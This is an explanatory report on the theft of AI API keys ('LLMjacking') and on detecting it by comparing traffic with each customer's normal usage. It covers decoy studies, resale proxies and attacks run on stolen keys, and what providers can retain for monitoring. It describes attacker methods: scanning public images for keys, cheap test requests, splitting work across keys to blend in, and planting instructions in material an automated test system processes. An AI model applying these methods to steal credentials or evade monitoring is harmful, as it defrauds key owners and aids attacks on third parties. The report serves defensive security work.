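# Detecting stolen AI model keys by comparing usage with each customer's normal pattern

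## What is an API key, and why does theft call for behavioural detection?

An API key is a secret string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service, so that the service can recognise the customer and bill the right account. (API stands for application programming interface, the set of requests that one program can make of another.) Companies that run AI models and sell access to them over the internet, known as model providers, issue these keys to their customers. Anyone who steals a key can use the models at the customer's expense, and the provider's records will show the customer as the sender. A thief with a working key also passes the ordinary login check as easily as the customer does. One way to catch the thief is behavioural detection, which means learning how each customer normally uses the models and watching for changes, especially towards hacking.

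### How a program buys answers

A company that uses an AI model, for example to sort customer emails, usually relies on a provider that runs the model on its own machines. The company's program sends the provider a request containing the model's name, the text to process, and the API key. The provider then sends back the model's answer.

Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, charges one rate for input tokens and another for output tokens, with a lower rate for input it has recently processed and kept ready. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for one of the strongest models on sale. At those rates, a hypothetical request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.6 cents for the input and 2 cents for the output, or 3.6 cents in total.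 A customer whose program sends a million of these requests in a month owes $36,000.

The account behind an API key has several layers. OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* describes an organisation, which is the customer, divided into projects, each with its own keys, members, spending limits and usage figures. A key can belong to a person or to a service account, which represents a piece of software. Anthropic has a similar scheme, with "workspaces" instead of projects. These layers matter for detection because the traffic on one key may come from a single nightly script or from a whole team of programmers, and the script's normal pattern is much easier to learn.

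### Why a thief passes the login check

An API key is a bearer secret, so whoever holds it can use it without proving anything else, as with a cloakroom ticket. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it. "Token" here means a string that grants access, not the units of text that AI providers bill for.

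Anthropic's *Authentication* describes the company's API keys as static secrets that the customer's program sends with every request. The provider's server looks up the key and, if it is active, runs the model. Nobody types a password or confirms a code on a phone, because the keys are meant to let software work unattended. A thief's request with a copied key therefore passes the same check as the customer's.

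To reduce the risk from theft, Anthropic's customers can give a key a lifetime as short as three hours or restrict it to a list of approved internet addresses. They can also avoid long-lived keys by having each program fetch a short-lived credential from an identity service they already trust. A customer who adopts all these measures is much harder to steal from, but they are mostly optional, and keys can be set never to expire unless the customer's own policy forbids it. Anthropic also warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier in the authentication chain can undermine short-lived credentials. An address list doesn't stop a thief working inside the customer's own network.

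Cancelling a stolen key takes effect within a few seconds, according to OpenAI's *API Overview*, but noticing the theft takes longer. OpenAI's spending alerts notify the customer without stopping any requests, and a spending limit stops them only if the customer has turned on enforcement. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that many providers set no ceiling on use and bill in cycles, so a victim may learn of the theft only after the thief has used a huge number of tokens. In cases it handled, charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone found and contained the problem.

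### Keys, cloud credentials and login sessions

People speak loosely of "stolen AI keys", but thieves reach models through several sorts of credential, and these differ in what else they open.

A provider's own key, such as one from OpenAI or Anthropic, gives access to that provider's models and to the stored files and other resources that go with them. Thieves find these keys in badly secured file shares and code repositories, or steal them with malware. Some of this malware now searches for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may hold keys in plain text, according to Google research that SecurityBrief reported in September 2026.

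A cloud credential can give access to much more than AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also offer AI models from other companies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers use Anthropic's Claude models with the same credentials that control access to the rest of their account. The secret part of such a credential stays on the customer's machine, and each request carries only a signature computed from it, so the credential is not strictly a bearer token. This makes little difference once a thief has copied the secret, because the thief can then compute valid signatures too. AWS also issues true bearer keys for Bedrock, its service for AI models. AWS's *API keys* says that short-term keys last at most 12 hours and recommends long-term ones only for exploration.

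A cloud credential with enough permissions lets its holder turn on AI models that the customer has never used. In one intrusion that Google described, the attacker got into a victim's cloud through an exposed access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and then enabled AI services in that cloud. Such a victim may never have used AI services before, so even the attacker's first request would be unusual for that account.

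When a person logs in through a browser, the website stores a session token there so that they don't have to enter a password on every page. Malicious software can copy this token. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by Okta, a company that sells login systems, explains that an attacker who replays the copied token skips the login screen and any second check, such as a code sent to a phone. Okta examined data that criminals had released in August 2026 from 5,871 infected machines and found thousands of session tokens that had not yet expired. A stolen session can also give an attacker API keys. Unit 42 notes that thieves use captured developer accounts to create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts.

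### LLMjacking and its motives

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) defines "LLMjacking" as illegally obtaining access, most often with stolen credentials, to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model that produces text. The research team at Sysdig, a security company, says it coined the term. It dates from May 2024, when *LLMjacking*, by Sysdig's Brucato (2024), described thieves who had taken cloud credentials from a vulnerable web server and used them to access LLMs. Unit 42 prefers "token jacking", but the older term is still in use, as in Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026).

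Brucato also estimated the worst-case cost of such access to a victim. At the time, Amazon allowed up to 500,000 tokens a minute on Anthropic's Claude 2 model, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand. That is $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. A thief who used the full allowance in four of Amazon's regions would cost the victim $46,080 a day. Four months later, Sysdig put the daily figure for a newer model above $100,000.

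Some thieves only want to use the models for free. When Sysdig read the prompts that attackers had sent through stolen cloud accounts, about 95% were role-play, mostly sexual conversations with an invented character. One prompt came from a student at a university in Russia, which Amazon had stopped serving, who wanted help with a diploma project about a chatbot for timetables and grades. The 95% figure may not hold more widely, because it comes from one company's observations of one cloud service in 2024, and only covers attackers who had not checked whether they were being recorded.

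Other thieves sell the access they steal. Brucato found signs of a reverse proxy, a program that accepts requests from many people and passes them on through a pool of accounts without revealing the credentials. Such resale services have since become a large trade, and Unit 42 has seen thieves add an exposed credential to one within minutes. Okta found sellers offering 70 to 90% off subscription prices. Not all of the access on sale is stolen. One service in Okta's study said it ran on accounts opened to collect free sign-up credit. Comparing usage with a customer's past behaviour does little to detect these accounts, because they never had an honest owner whose usage could serve as a baseline.

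The third motive is to attack other people under the customer's name. A criminal who used his own account would risk losing it and leaving a trail. Security Affairs, reporting on Google's findings from early 2026, says that attackers need stolen keys to misuse AI on a large scale. It also reports that Xanthorox, an "AI for crime" advertised as a custom system, ran on commercial and open-source AI tools. This motive leads to the most harm, because the victims include people who never had any dealings with the customer or the provider. It should also produce the most visible change in the content of requests, unless the customer does security work.

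### Known attacks and departures from normal

Security engineers have two main ways to find an intruder who has got past the login. One is to look for things already known to be bad. The thieves Brucato described tested each cloud credential with a deliberately faulty request. The resulting error revealed whether the credential could reach a model, so Sysdig offered its customers a rule that raises a warning whenever Bedrock returns that type of error to a model request. The rule is easy to run and looks for something specific, but an honest programmer's mistake can also trigger it. A misuse classifier, which automatically judges whether content looks harmful regardless of who sent it, also looks for things known to be bad.

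The Russian student's case shows the limits of this approach. He requested help with ordinary coursework, and the only problem was that someone else was paying for it. Hacking requests, on the other hand, can look harmful when they are legitimate. A firm that tests its clients' defences may ask a model to look for weaknesses in a network every working day, but the same request from a payroll company's account would be alarming. To tell these cases apart, the provider needs to know what is normal for each account.

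The other approach, looking for departures from normal, is much older than LLMs. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, begins its timeline in 1980, when James P. Anderson wrote that audit records, a computer's logs of what its users do, could reveal misuse. The chapter says most people regard Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* as the seminal work. Denning presented the paper in 1986 and published the more commonly cited journal version in 1987.

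Her premise was that someone who breaks into a system will use it abnormally, so her model looks for abnormal use and does not need a list of known attacks. In the model, subjects (users, or programs acting for them) act on objects such as files and programs, and the computer writes an audit record of each action. It also keeps statistical profiles of how each subject normally behaves towards particular objects, such as how often a user logs in or how much processor time a program takes. When new activity does not fit a profile, the system writes an anomaly record noting the type of event, when it happened, and which profile it departed from. A security officer can then investigate.

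One of Denning's examples was the masquerader, who logs in with another person's password. Such an intruder might connect at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar place, and browse directories and check the state of the system instead of editing and compiling programs as the real owner would. Model providers now face a similar problem, with an API key in place of the password and requests to a model in place of commands. A customer's baseline profile is a statistical description of how that customer normally uses the model, and a deviation score measures how much new traffic differs from that profile. Unit 42 recommends that customers themselves use a simple version of this method, an alert when usage changes drastically from an established baseline.

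The premise can fail in two ways. A thief may use the key much as the customer does, by chance or on purpose, and an honest customer's usage may change sharply within hours of launching a new product.

### Measuring a detector

Four figures describe how well a detector handles this. The examples all use an invented provider with 100,000 legitimate keys and 50 stolen keys in use in one month. Its detector flags 40 of the stolen keys and 200 of the legitimate ones.

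| Measure | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | The share of stolen keys in use that the detector flags | 40 of 50 stolen keys, or 80% |
| False alarm rate | The share of legitimate keys that the detector flags in a given period | 200 of 100,000 legitimate keys, or 0.2% a month |
| Precision | The share of alarms that are true | 40 of 240 alarms, or about 17% |
| Detection delay | The time, or number of requests, between the start of misuse and the alarm | A thief starts at 9:00 and the alarm comes at 15:00, after 3,000 requests: six hours, or 3,000 requests |

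The second and third rows describe the same detector in the same month. It raises no alarm for 99.8% of honest customers, but five out of six of its alarms are still false because honest customers far outnumber thieves.

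## What have thieves done with stolen keys?

A stolen key usually passes through four stages. Someone finds it, tests it with a cheap request, and stores or sells it, and then someone uses it heavily. The best timings for the early stages come from decoy studies, in which researchers deliberately expose keys and watch who takes them. The evidence on heavy use comes from companies that investigated real thefts, and they publish much less, often just a sum of money.

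### Finding the key

*Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) describes a four-month decoy study by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University. They published 300 container images, which are packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run, on eight public registries, where anyone can download them. Developers sometimes leave secrets in such images, and an earlier analysis of more than 300,000 images found some type of secret in 8.5% of them. Each decoy was a copy of nginx, a common web server, with AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys planted in it. The researchers did not advertise the images.

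The first 100 images all went to Docker Hub, a registry with over 14 million images. The fastest thief used an AWS key 7.86 seconds after the image appeared. The median wait was 51 seconds, and thieves had used all the AWS keys within 15 minutes. The researchers wrote that publication and compromise are "for practical purposes, the same event". An owner who watched Docker Hub's download counter would usually have learned of the theft too late, because the counter lags by about five to six minutes.

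The thieves are this fast because their programs download little of the software and rarely run it. In the researchers' reconstruction, a bot checks the list of newly published images, reads each one's build history to guess which parts hold credentials, downloads only those parts, and searches them for strings that look like keys. The researchers set hidden tripwires to detect anyone running an image. None went off in the first round, and only three did in the second, which covered 200 images.

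Thieves also search for keys outside container images. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals and spies who used the company's Claude models. One French-speaking criminal, alias frkoo, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps with ten rented machines and searched their code for secrets. Thieves now do some of this work with AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in many steps by itself. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google traced one campaign to an intruder whose agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

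Removing a key from a published Docker image doesn't cancel the key. Flare's *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* reports that developers often removed the leaked secret, but that 75% failed to revoke or replace the key. Copies of those keys kept working for months or years.

All of this happens on other companies' servers. The model provider's own traffic records show nothing until someone tries the key.

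### The test request

Thieves can try a stolen key within seconds. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes a small fleet of decoy servers holding fake settings files, with AWS credentials that raised an alert whenever someone used them. Over six days, one operator working from rented Google Cloud machines took 53 of these credentials. The operator tried each one on Amazon's Bedrock service within ten seconds of taking it, always on the cheapest text-generating model.

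While looking for files, the operator's script changed the label by which a program identifies itself to a website, posing as dozens or even hundreds of different visitors, including the crawlers of well-known AI companies. These labels are easy to forge, so they are weak evidence of who sent a request. In the last theft, the Bedrock request came from a machine that had never visited any of the decoy servers, so a provider that only blocked the addresses of known scanners would have let it through.

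At Stony Brook, almost every bot began by asking AWS whose credential it held, which doesn't involve a model, and about half of the internet addresses never went further. Thieves have to test a model provider's own key another way. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on Google's investigations, describes thieves asking the model for a one-token answer. If an answer comes back, the key works. At the Claude Fable 5.2 price of $40 per million output tokens, that answer costs four thousandths of a cent, too little to trigger any spending alert.

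Sysdig's 2024 rule detects the error caused by a faulty test request, so it would miss a valid request for a one-token answer. Google now recommends watching for unusually small requests instead. A small request is weak evidence by itself, since an honest programmer may also send one to check a connection. It would be much more unusual on the account of a company that only sends long customer emails.

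Thieves also learn from the test what a key is allowed to do. In the second Stony Brook round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions. Thieves emptied the balances of unrestricted keys but used none of the restricted ones to consume tokens.

### Waiting for a buyer

After testing a key, thieves may stop using it for a while. The OpenAI decoys received small bursts of requests each time the researchers published an image, and then nothing for several weeks. About a month after the last image went up, someone sent 143 requests through a single key in less than 24 hours, used more than 18 million input tokens and emptied the account. Thieves drained the Claude keys sooner, in a single day, after an image update on the eighth day.

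Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that the people who found the keys sold them, and that the buyers waited before using them. They call this speculation, and a finder with a long backlog of keys would produce the same delay. Anthropic's investigators did see criminals test credentials in batches, grade them by resale value and keep stores of working keys. But the Unit 42 cases showed that thieves can add an exposed credential to a resale service within minutes.

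The 143 requests averaged about 126,000 input tokens each, roughly the length of a novel. On a busy customer's key, 143 extra requests in a day would go unnoticed, but requests of that size might not. A detector that only counts requests would therefore do worse here than one that also records their length. The study can't show how long a thief would have kept using a real customer's key, because the decoy accounts had limited balances that ran out.

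### Resale services

The heaviest use comes from resale services, which Unit 42 calls transfer stations and Google calls "LLM Mixers". Many run on one of a few free reverse-proxy programs, which rotate the credentials, rewrite requests into a standard form and bill the buyers. Unit 42 says many buyers are developers who just want cheap access. Some services also help rival model makers train on the answers of leading models, which is known as distillation.

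Google's investigators named one such service, Jet Night, which sold supposedly unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month. According to Antipov, someone in that case sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 a second, and Jet Night left the victim with almost $1 million in charges.

The $1 million in charges probably built up over several days. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that figure and the eight hours as if they came from separate cases, and neither account places the $1 million within the eight hours. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google on charges above $100,000 in a single day and "cumulative charges" that reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked access.

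Unit 42's cases are of similar size. It says transfer stations can generate tens of millions of requests a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees. Its list of traces from recent cases contains twelve internet addresses that sent malicious requests, and one software label. So a resale service's traffic can appear to come from a few machines running one program, even though the requests come from many strangers with unrelated interests. Both the source of the traffic and the variety of requests are unusual for a customer whose key normally serves one application.

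Some thieves don't use one key long enough to form a pattern. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud, while watching the billing page to see how much damage the work had done. A new account has no past usage to compare with, so profiling each credential doesn't help. Profiling the whole customer could still work, because few companies create and delete accounts all day. Another group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, got in through a piece of software's misconfigured key, tried to create more keys, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges.

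The buyers can become victims too. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold "discounted Claude access" but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole the customers' real Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. In a similar scheme, a malicious program stayed on the victim's device and sent the thief each new login as it appeared, so cancelling a stolen credential achieves little while such a program is running.

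### A large bill that nobody noticed

In March 2026, a sudden large bill caused by theft went unnoticed for three weeks, although such a bill should be the easiest sign of theft to see. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published an unusually frank account of what happened.

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a login page. A bug silently switched off the login, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and got one agent's API key by asking the agent for it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key for about $600,000 worth of model usage, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR doesn't say what the attacker used the models for. It also did not name the provider, as The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) notes.

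METR gives three reasons for missing it. Its staff were used to experiments that consume huge numbers of tokens and to strange error messages about usage limits, many of which meant nothing. Its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit those limits. The provider had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no surprisingly large bill and, at the time, could not set a spending limit on the key.

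METR's own staff eventually realised that the increase did not belong to any evaluation and told the provider. Their account mentions no warning from the provider. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and set up monitoring for unusual use of its keys, which is a customer's version of a baseline profile. The case also shows that such a profile can easily miss a thief when the customer's normal month contains enormous, irregular experiments.

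### Keys that paid for attacks

In other cases thieves used the keys to break into computers. One case in Anthropic's report involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. During several break-ins they took the target's AI keys from its software suppliers. An attacker then used one of these keys for roughly three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain, probing an online identity platform and continuing an attack on a non-profit. frkoo also used the key to develop a website for selling stolen payment-card records. Much of the programming for a criminal shop is the same as for an honest one, so a misuse classifier could easily miss those requests, but they might still look out of place on the account of a customer who never builds shops.

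Another group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, had a history of attacking hotel-booking and financial companies. It obtained an AI company's keys for several model providers by planting instructions in material that the company's automated test system would process. The group's tools then switched from its own keys to the victim's while it continued to attack the victim and unrelated targets. Usage of the victim's keys would have changed abruptly, because a complete attack operation moved onto them at once. A later campaign from the same machines targeted about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to find a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

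The third case is the most worrying for detection. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and AI agents helped with reconnaissance, code review and checking findings. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that looked for keys in public containers and tested them, and a second component that spread requests across the keys that worked. Anthropic says this let the attacker's requests blend in with those of the keys' real owners.

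The attacker targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. The stolen material included records of party donors and members, student applications (some from minors) and a mailbox of 15,000 messages.

Anthropic says it disrupted all three operations. It does not say how many requests or tokens they used, what the keys' owners paid, whether any owner noticed, or what first alerted Anthropic. Those details are needed to judge whether comparing usage with each customer's past usage would have caught the attackers sooner.

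Criminals now sell tools that run on stolen keys. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one called MONST3R-AI, which the security company Bitsight found on a restricted criminal forum. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, a spending cap and a list of targets, and an agent searches the targets for weaknesses. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. Bitsight expects criminals to trade stolen keys solely to run such scanners.

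Bitsight also saw skilled criminals taking more interest in models that anyone can download and run on rented machines. No model provider sees those requests, so comparing usage with a customer's normal pattern can't detect this use.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Kind of key | Use | Known volume | How long it lasted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stony Brook decoy | OpenAI key | Not disclosed | 143 requests, over 18 million input tokens | Under 24 hours, until the credit ran out | The researchers, who were watching |
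| Jet Night's victim | Not disclosed | Resale | Almost $1 million; over 500,000 requests in under eight hours | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| UNC6993's victim | Cloud key belonging to software | Creating more keys, running models | Over $100,000 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Cases handled by Unit 42 | Exposed credentials | Resale | Nearly $1 million | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| METR | Provider key | Not disclosed | About $600,000 | Three weeks | METR's staff |
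| ShinyHunters affiliates | AI key of an Anthropic customer | Attacks, building a criminal shop | Not disclosed | About three weeks | Anthropic disrupted it; whether the owner noticed is not disclosed |
| GTG-50020 | An AI company's keys for several providers | Attacks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic disrupted it; whether the owner noticed is not disclosed |
| Hacktivist | Keys from public containers | Attacks on 42 organisations | Not disclosed | One month | Anthropic disrupted it; whether the owners noticed is not disclosed |

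In the volume column, investigators give the damage in dollars for cases where thieves resold access, but give no figure for cases where they attacked other organisations. This may be because a large bill prompts resale victims to contact an investigator, while attackers who spend little don't cause one.

Suppose a customer normally spends $1,200 a day. A resale service that added $100,000 in one day would multiply that day's bill by more than 80, and even a crude alert would catch it. An attacker who spent $60 a day would add 5%. After three weeks, that would total $1,260, about one ordinary day's spending. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, each day's $60 would still buy five million input tokens and half a million output tokens.

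We don't know whether the real attacks were that small. The hacktivist's agents may well have used many tokens, and the fact that attacks ran uninterrupted for three weeks or a month doesn't prove the bills were small, since METR missed a huge bill for just as long. But an attacker can keep each owner's bill small. The hacktivist divided the work among many keys, and MONST3R-AI lets its buyer set the cap. A spending alert may never go off for thefts like these, so the provider has to look at what the requests contain and how they differ from the customer's usual ones.

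## What can a provider see of each customer's traffic?

The company that runs the model has to process each whole request, including its text, to answer it. How much of the request the company may keep afterwards, and who may read it, depends on the customer's contract, the model, and whether the customer bought access directly or through a cloud company. A provider may therefore have a detailed record of one customer's normal usage but little more than token counts for another.

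### The fields in one request

Metadata is information about a request, such as when it arrived and how long it was. Content is the text and files in the request, plus the model's answer.

| Group | Field | What might change when a thief takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Time | Requests arrive all night from a company that works office hours |
| Metadata | API key | A key that a programmer made for a test, then left idle, becomes busy |
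| Metadata | Network address | Requests come from a country or hosting company new to the account |
| Metadata | Client software | The label of the customer's own program gives way to that of a resale proxy |
| Metadata | Model | A customer of a cheap model switches to the most expensive one |
| Metadata | Token counts | One-token answers appear, or prompts as long as a novel |
| Metadata | Tool definitions (the outside programs that the model may ask to use) | A request offers the model a command line instead of a calendar |
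| Metadata | Errors | The key tries models it has no permission to use, or keeps hitting usage limits |
| Metadata | Cost | The daily bill jumps |
| Content | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | The usual instructions disappear |
| Content | User text | The subject, language or writing style changes |
| Content | Files | Program code from a stranger's website replaces invoices |
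| Content | Tool results (what those outside programs send back) | The model receives lists of weaknesses in machines that the customer doesn't own |
| Content | Answers | The model writes attack code, or refuses far more often |

None of these changes proves a theft. Many customers, for example, run their programs on rented machines whose addresses change. The provider can usually learn more from the content of the requests. A customer's program may send the same system prompt thousands of times a day, so a request without it stands out. However, a thief may have found the prompt in the same file as the key and could send it too. Tool results are harder to disguise, because an agent attacking a hotel has to read what the hotel's computers send back.

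Companies draw the line between metadata and content in different places. OpenAI counts a structured output schema, a template for the layout of an answer, as "system data", along with billing information and usage statistics. Anthropic's *API and data retention* groups tool definitions with the conversation and the system prompt as the contents of a message thread. If a customer has not allowed the provider to keep content, a provider that treats tool definitions as content would have to delete them, even though the sudden appearance of a command-line tool is one of the clearest hints of hacking.

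### One key, many people

Customers often use their keys to send other people's requests. A tutoring app, for example, may send thousands of students' questions through one key, and the provider then sees a single customer with a very wide mix of subjects.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a gateway through which businesses can route their AI requests. *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, by Cloudflare engineers Lu, Johnson and Kumar, compares an agent that summarises support tickets every three hours with a person whose prompts and hours vary. A change that would be normal for the person may be a warning sign in the agent's traffic. Misuse of the tutoring app's key would be even harder to spot, because the app covers so many subjects that few requests would look out of place.

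A provider can see which requests came from the same end user if the customer attaches a safety identifier, a code for that user, to each request. OpenAI recommends sending a stable identifier with every request but doesn't require it. The customer creates the code by hashing the user's email address or internal ID. The same input always produces the same code, so OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning the address. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* suggests a session ID, which may last only for one visit and so gives little history.

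Suppose a platform has 5,000 users who each send 20 requests a day, or 100,000 in total. A thief who adds 400 requests a day raises the total by 0.4%, which nobody would notice. But if the thief's requests all carry one user identifier, the provider sees a new user who sends 20 times as many requests as the average user.

The customer's own program attaches the identifier, so a thief who has only the key can leave it out or make one up, and OpenAI can't tell from a hash whether a real person is behind it. A missing identifier would be good evidence of theft on an account that always sends one. An unfamiliar identifier is much weaker evidence, because an honest platform gains new users every day.

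Identifiers also help a provider tell a stolen key from a misbehaving user. If every hacking request carries the identifier of someone who has used the platform for a year, that person, or whoever stole their login, is a more likely culprit than someone who stole the key. Without identifiers, the provider can't tell these cases apart, and *Cybersecurity checks* warns that OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation.

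### Zero data retention and short logs

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, answers and the results of misuse classifiers. It does not store prompts and answers for customers with a zero data retention agreement, each of whom it must approve. Customers who want their data stored outside the United States must accept this or a similar restriction on monitoring, so limited logs are normal for them.

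Providers can still keep some data about a customer's traffic under zero data retention. Anthropic runs classifiers on each request and keeps the results. If its systems flag a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that for OpenAI's models Google still records token counts and response times. A provider can therefore keep most of the metadata, but it can't compare today's text with last week's. It could in principle update a summary of the subjects each customer's requests cover and then discard the text, though a summary of confidential text may also be confidential.

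Anthropic says this loss matters particularly for stolen keys. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The company argues that checking each request and immediately discarding it is not enough, because a sophisticated attacker may spread the work over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work.

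In June 2026, Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, even for customers with zero data retention. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic does not say how many thefts the stored data has helped it catch.

Thirty days of logs is also a short record. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties used stolen keys for a month. By the end of that month, a 30-day log of one of those keys would have contained almost no usage from before the theft, so the provider would have had no clean period to compare with unless it had saved a summary of earlier usage.

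### Models sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, the model's developer may not see the traffic. The rules for Amazon Bedrock changed during 2026, so some earlier accounts are out of date. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and answers to Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* now says that Bedrock does not share content with model developers.

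The table shows the defaults as of late 2026. It draws on that document, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Anthropic's retention rules, and the data and monitoring pages of Google Cloud and Microsoft.

| Where the customer buys | Model | Text that the company stores for monitoring | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All of it, for up to 30 days | AWS, not Anthropic |
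| Amazon Bedrock | Older Claude models, such as Opus 4.8 | None | AWS, which may run automatic checks |
| Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI's models, except the freely downloadable ones | Only what a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | AWS, not OpenAI |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Claude Fable and Mythos; OpenAI's main GPT families | All of it, for up to 30 days | Google and, according to Google, the model's developer |
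| Google Cloud | Most of Google's own models | Prompts that a classifier finds suspicious, for up to 90 days | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | OpenAI's models | Samples, once there are signs of abuse | Microsoft, not OpenAI |
| Microsoft Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS, or Google Cloud managed by Anthropic | Claude | All of it for the strongest models, for 30 days | Anthropic |

Google Cloud says customers using Claude Fable 5 must share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic says the stored data stays within Google's environment. It is therefore unclear how much of this traffic Anthropic can check.

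The data a company stores affects which kind of detector it can build. Investigators can read a log of flagged traffic after a misuse classifier raises an alarm, but they can't tell from it what is normal for the customer. AWS could still profile the metadata of a customer using OpenAI's models on Bedrock, but it has no stored sample of that customer's ordinary prompts.

A cloud company can see things that a model's developer can't, such as new user accounts and changed permissions. On Bedrock, a customer with zero data retention has to change a setting before using Claude Fable 5.2, unless AWS has granted an exception. A thief who wanted to use that model would have to make the same change, and AWS could treat that change as a warning before the first prompt arrived.

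When a customer buys from several model providers, no provider sees all of that customer's usage. The group GTG-50020 stole one AI company's keys for several providers, and each provider could see only the later activity on its own service.

### Gateways that hide the sender

A gateway passes requests from many people or programs on to models, so the provider sees the gateway's network address and software instead of the sender's. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, says it can pass on a hashed version of the end-user identifier if a request includes one. Requests without an identifier share a single identity for the whole account, so a block that one end user triggers can affect everyone else.

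The gateway's operator may then have a better view of the traffic than the provider. Lu and colleagues describe how Cloudflare's gateway attaches a verified user ID to each request, so that a company can see which employee or agent sent it. They say a sudden change from an account's normal usage is often the first visible sign of a stolen credential. Cloudflare is selling the product, and its announcement does not report how many thefts the product has caught.

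If the thief has the provider's own key, however, the requests can bypass the gateway and never appear in its records. The provider would see requests from a new address using a key that had previously been used only through the gateway. This is a stronger sign of theft than most address changes, but only for customers who normally send all their traffic through the gateway.

### Summaries without human readers

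The best-known early attempt to study usage without having analysts read conversations is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. Clio used a model to summarise each conversation without private details, then grouped similar summaries, gave each group a title, and dropped groups that covered too few people. Analysts could then see, for example, that many people wanted help with website code. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam, though no single conversation broke the rules.

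Clio's privacy protection makes stolen keys harder to detect. It hides individuals by requiring a minimum group size, so it would remove a case as small and unusual as a thief using one customer's key. Detecting the thief requires a detailed summary of that customer's traffic over time.

Two systems from 2026 come closer to this. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related requests. For customers with zero data retention, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert and can share the text in an appeal.

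Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced soon afterwards, can also keep the text in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic says automatic systems examine a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen or leaked credentials. The alerts go to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. This suits stolen keys because the customer is best placed to know whether a strange request came from its own staff. But the customer has to act on the alert, and even an expert organisation can overlook the signs, as METR did during three weeks of theft. Storing the evidence in the customer's cloud is also risky if the thief has taken over that account. Neither company's announcement discusses this risk.

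The customer also needs some assurance that the software does only what the provider promises. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, names two techniques besides encryption. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator can't look inside, and remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties.

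### The privacy objection and the contract

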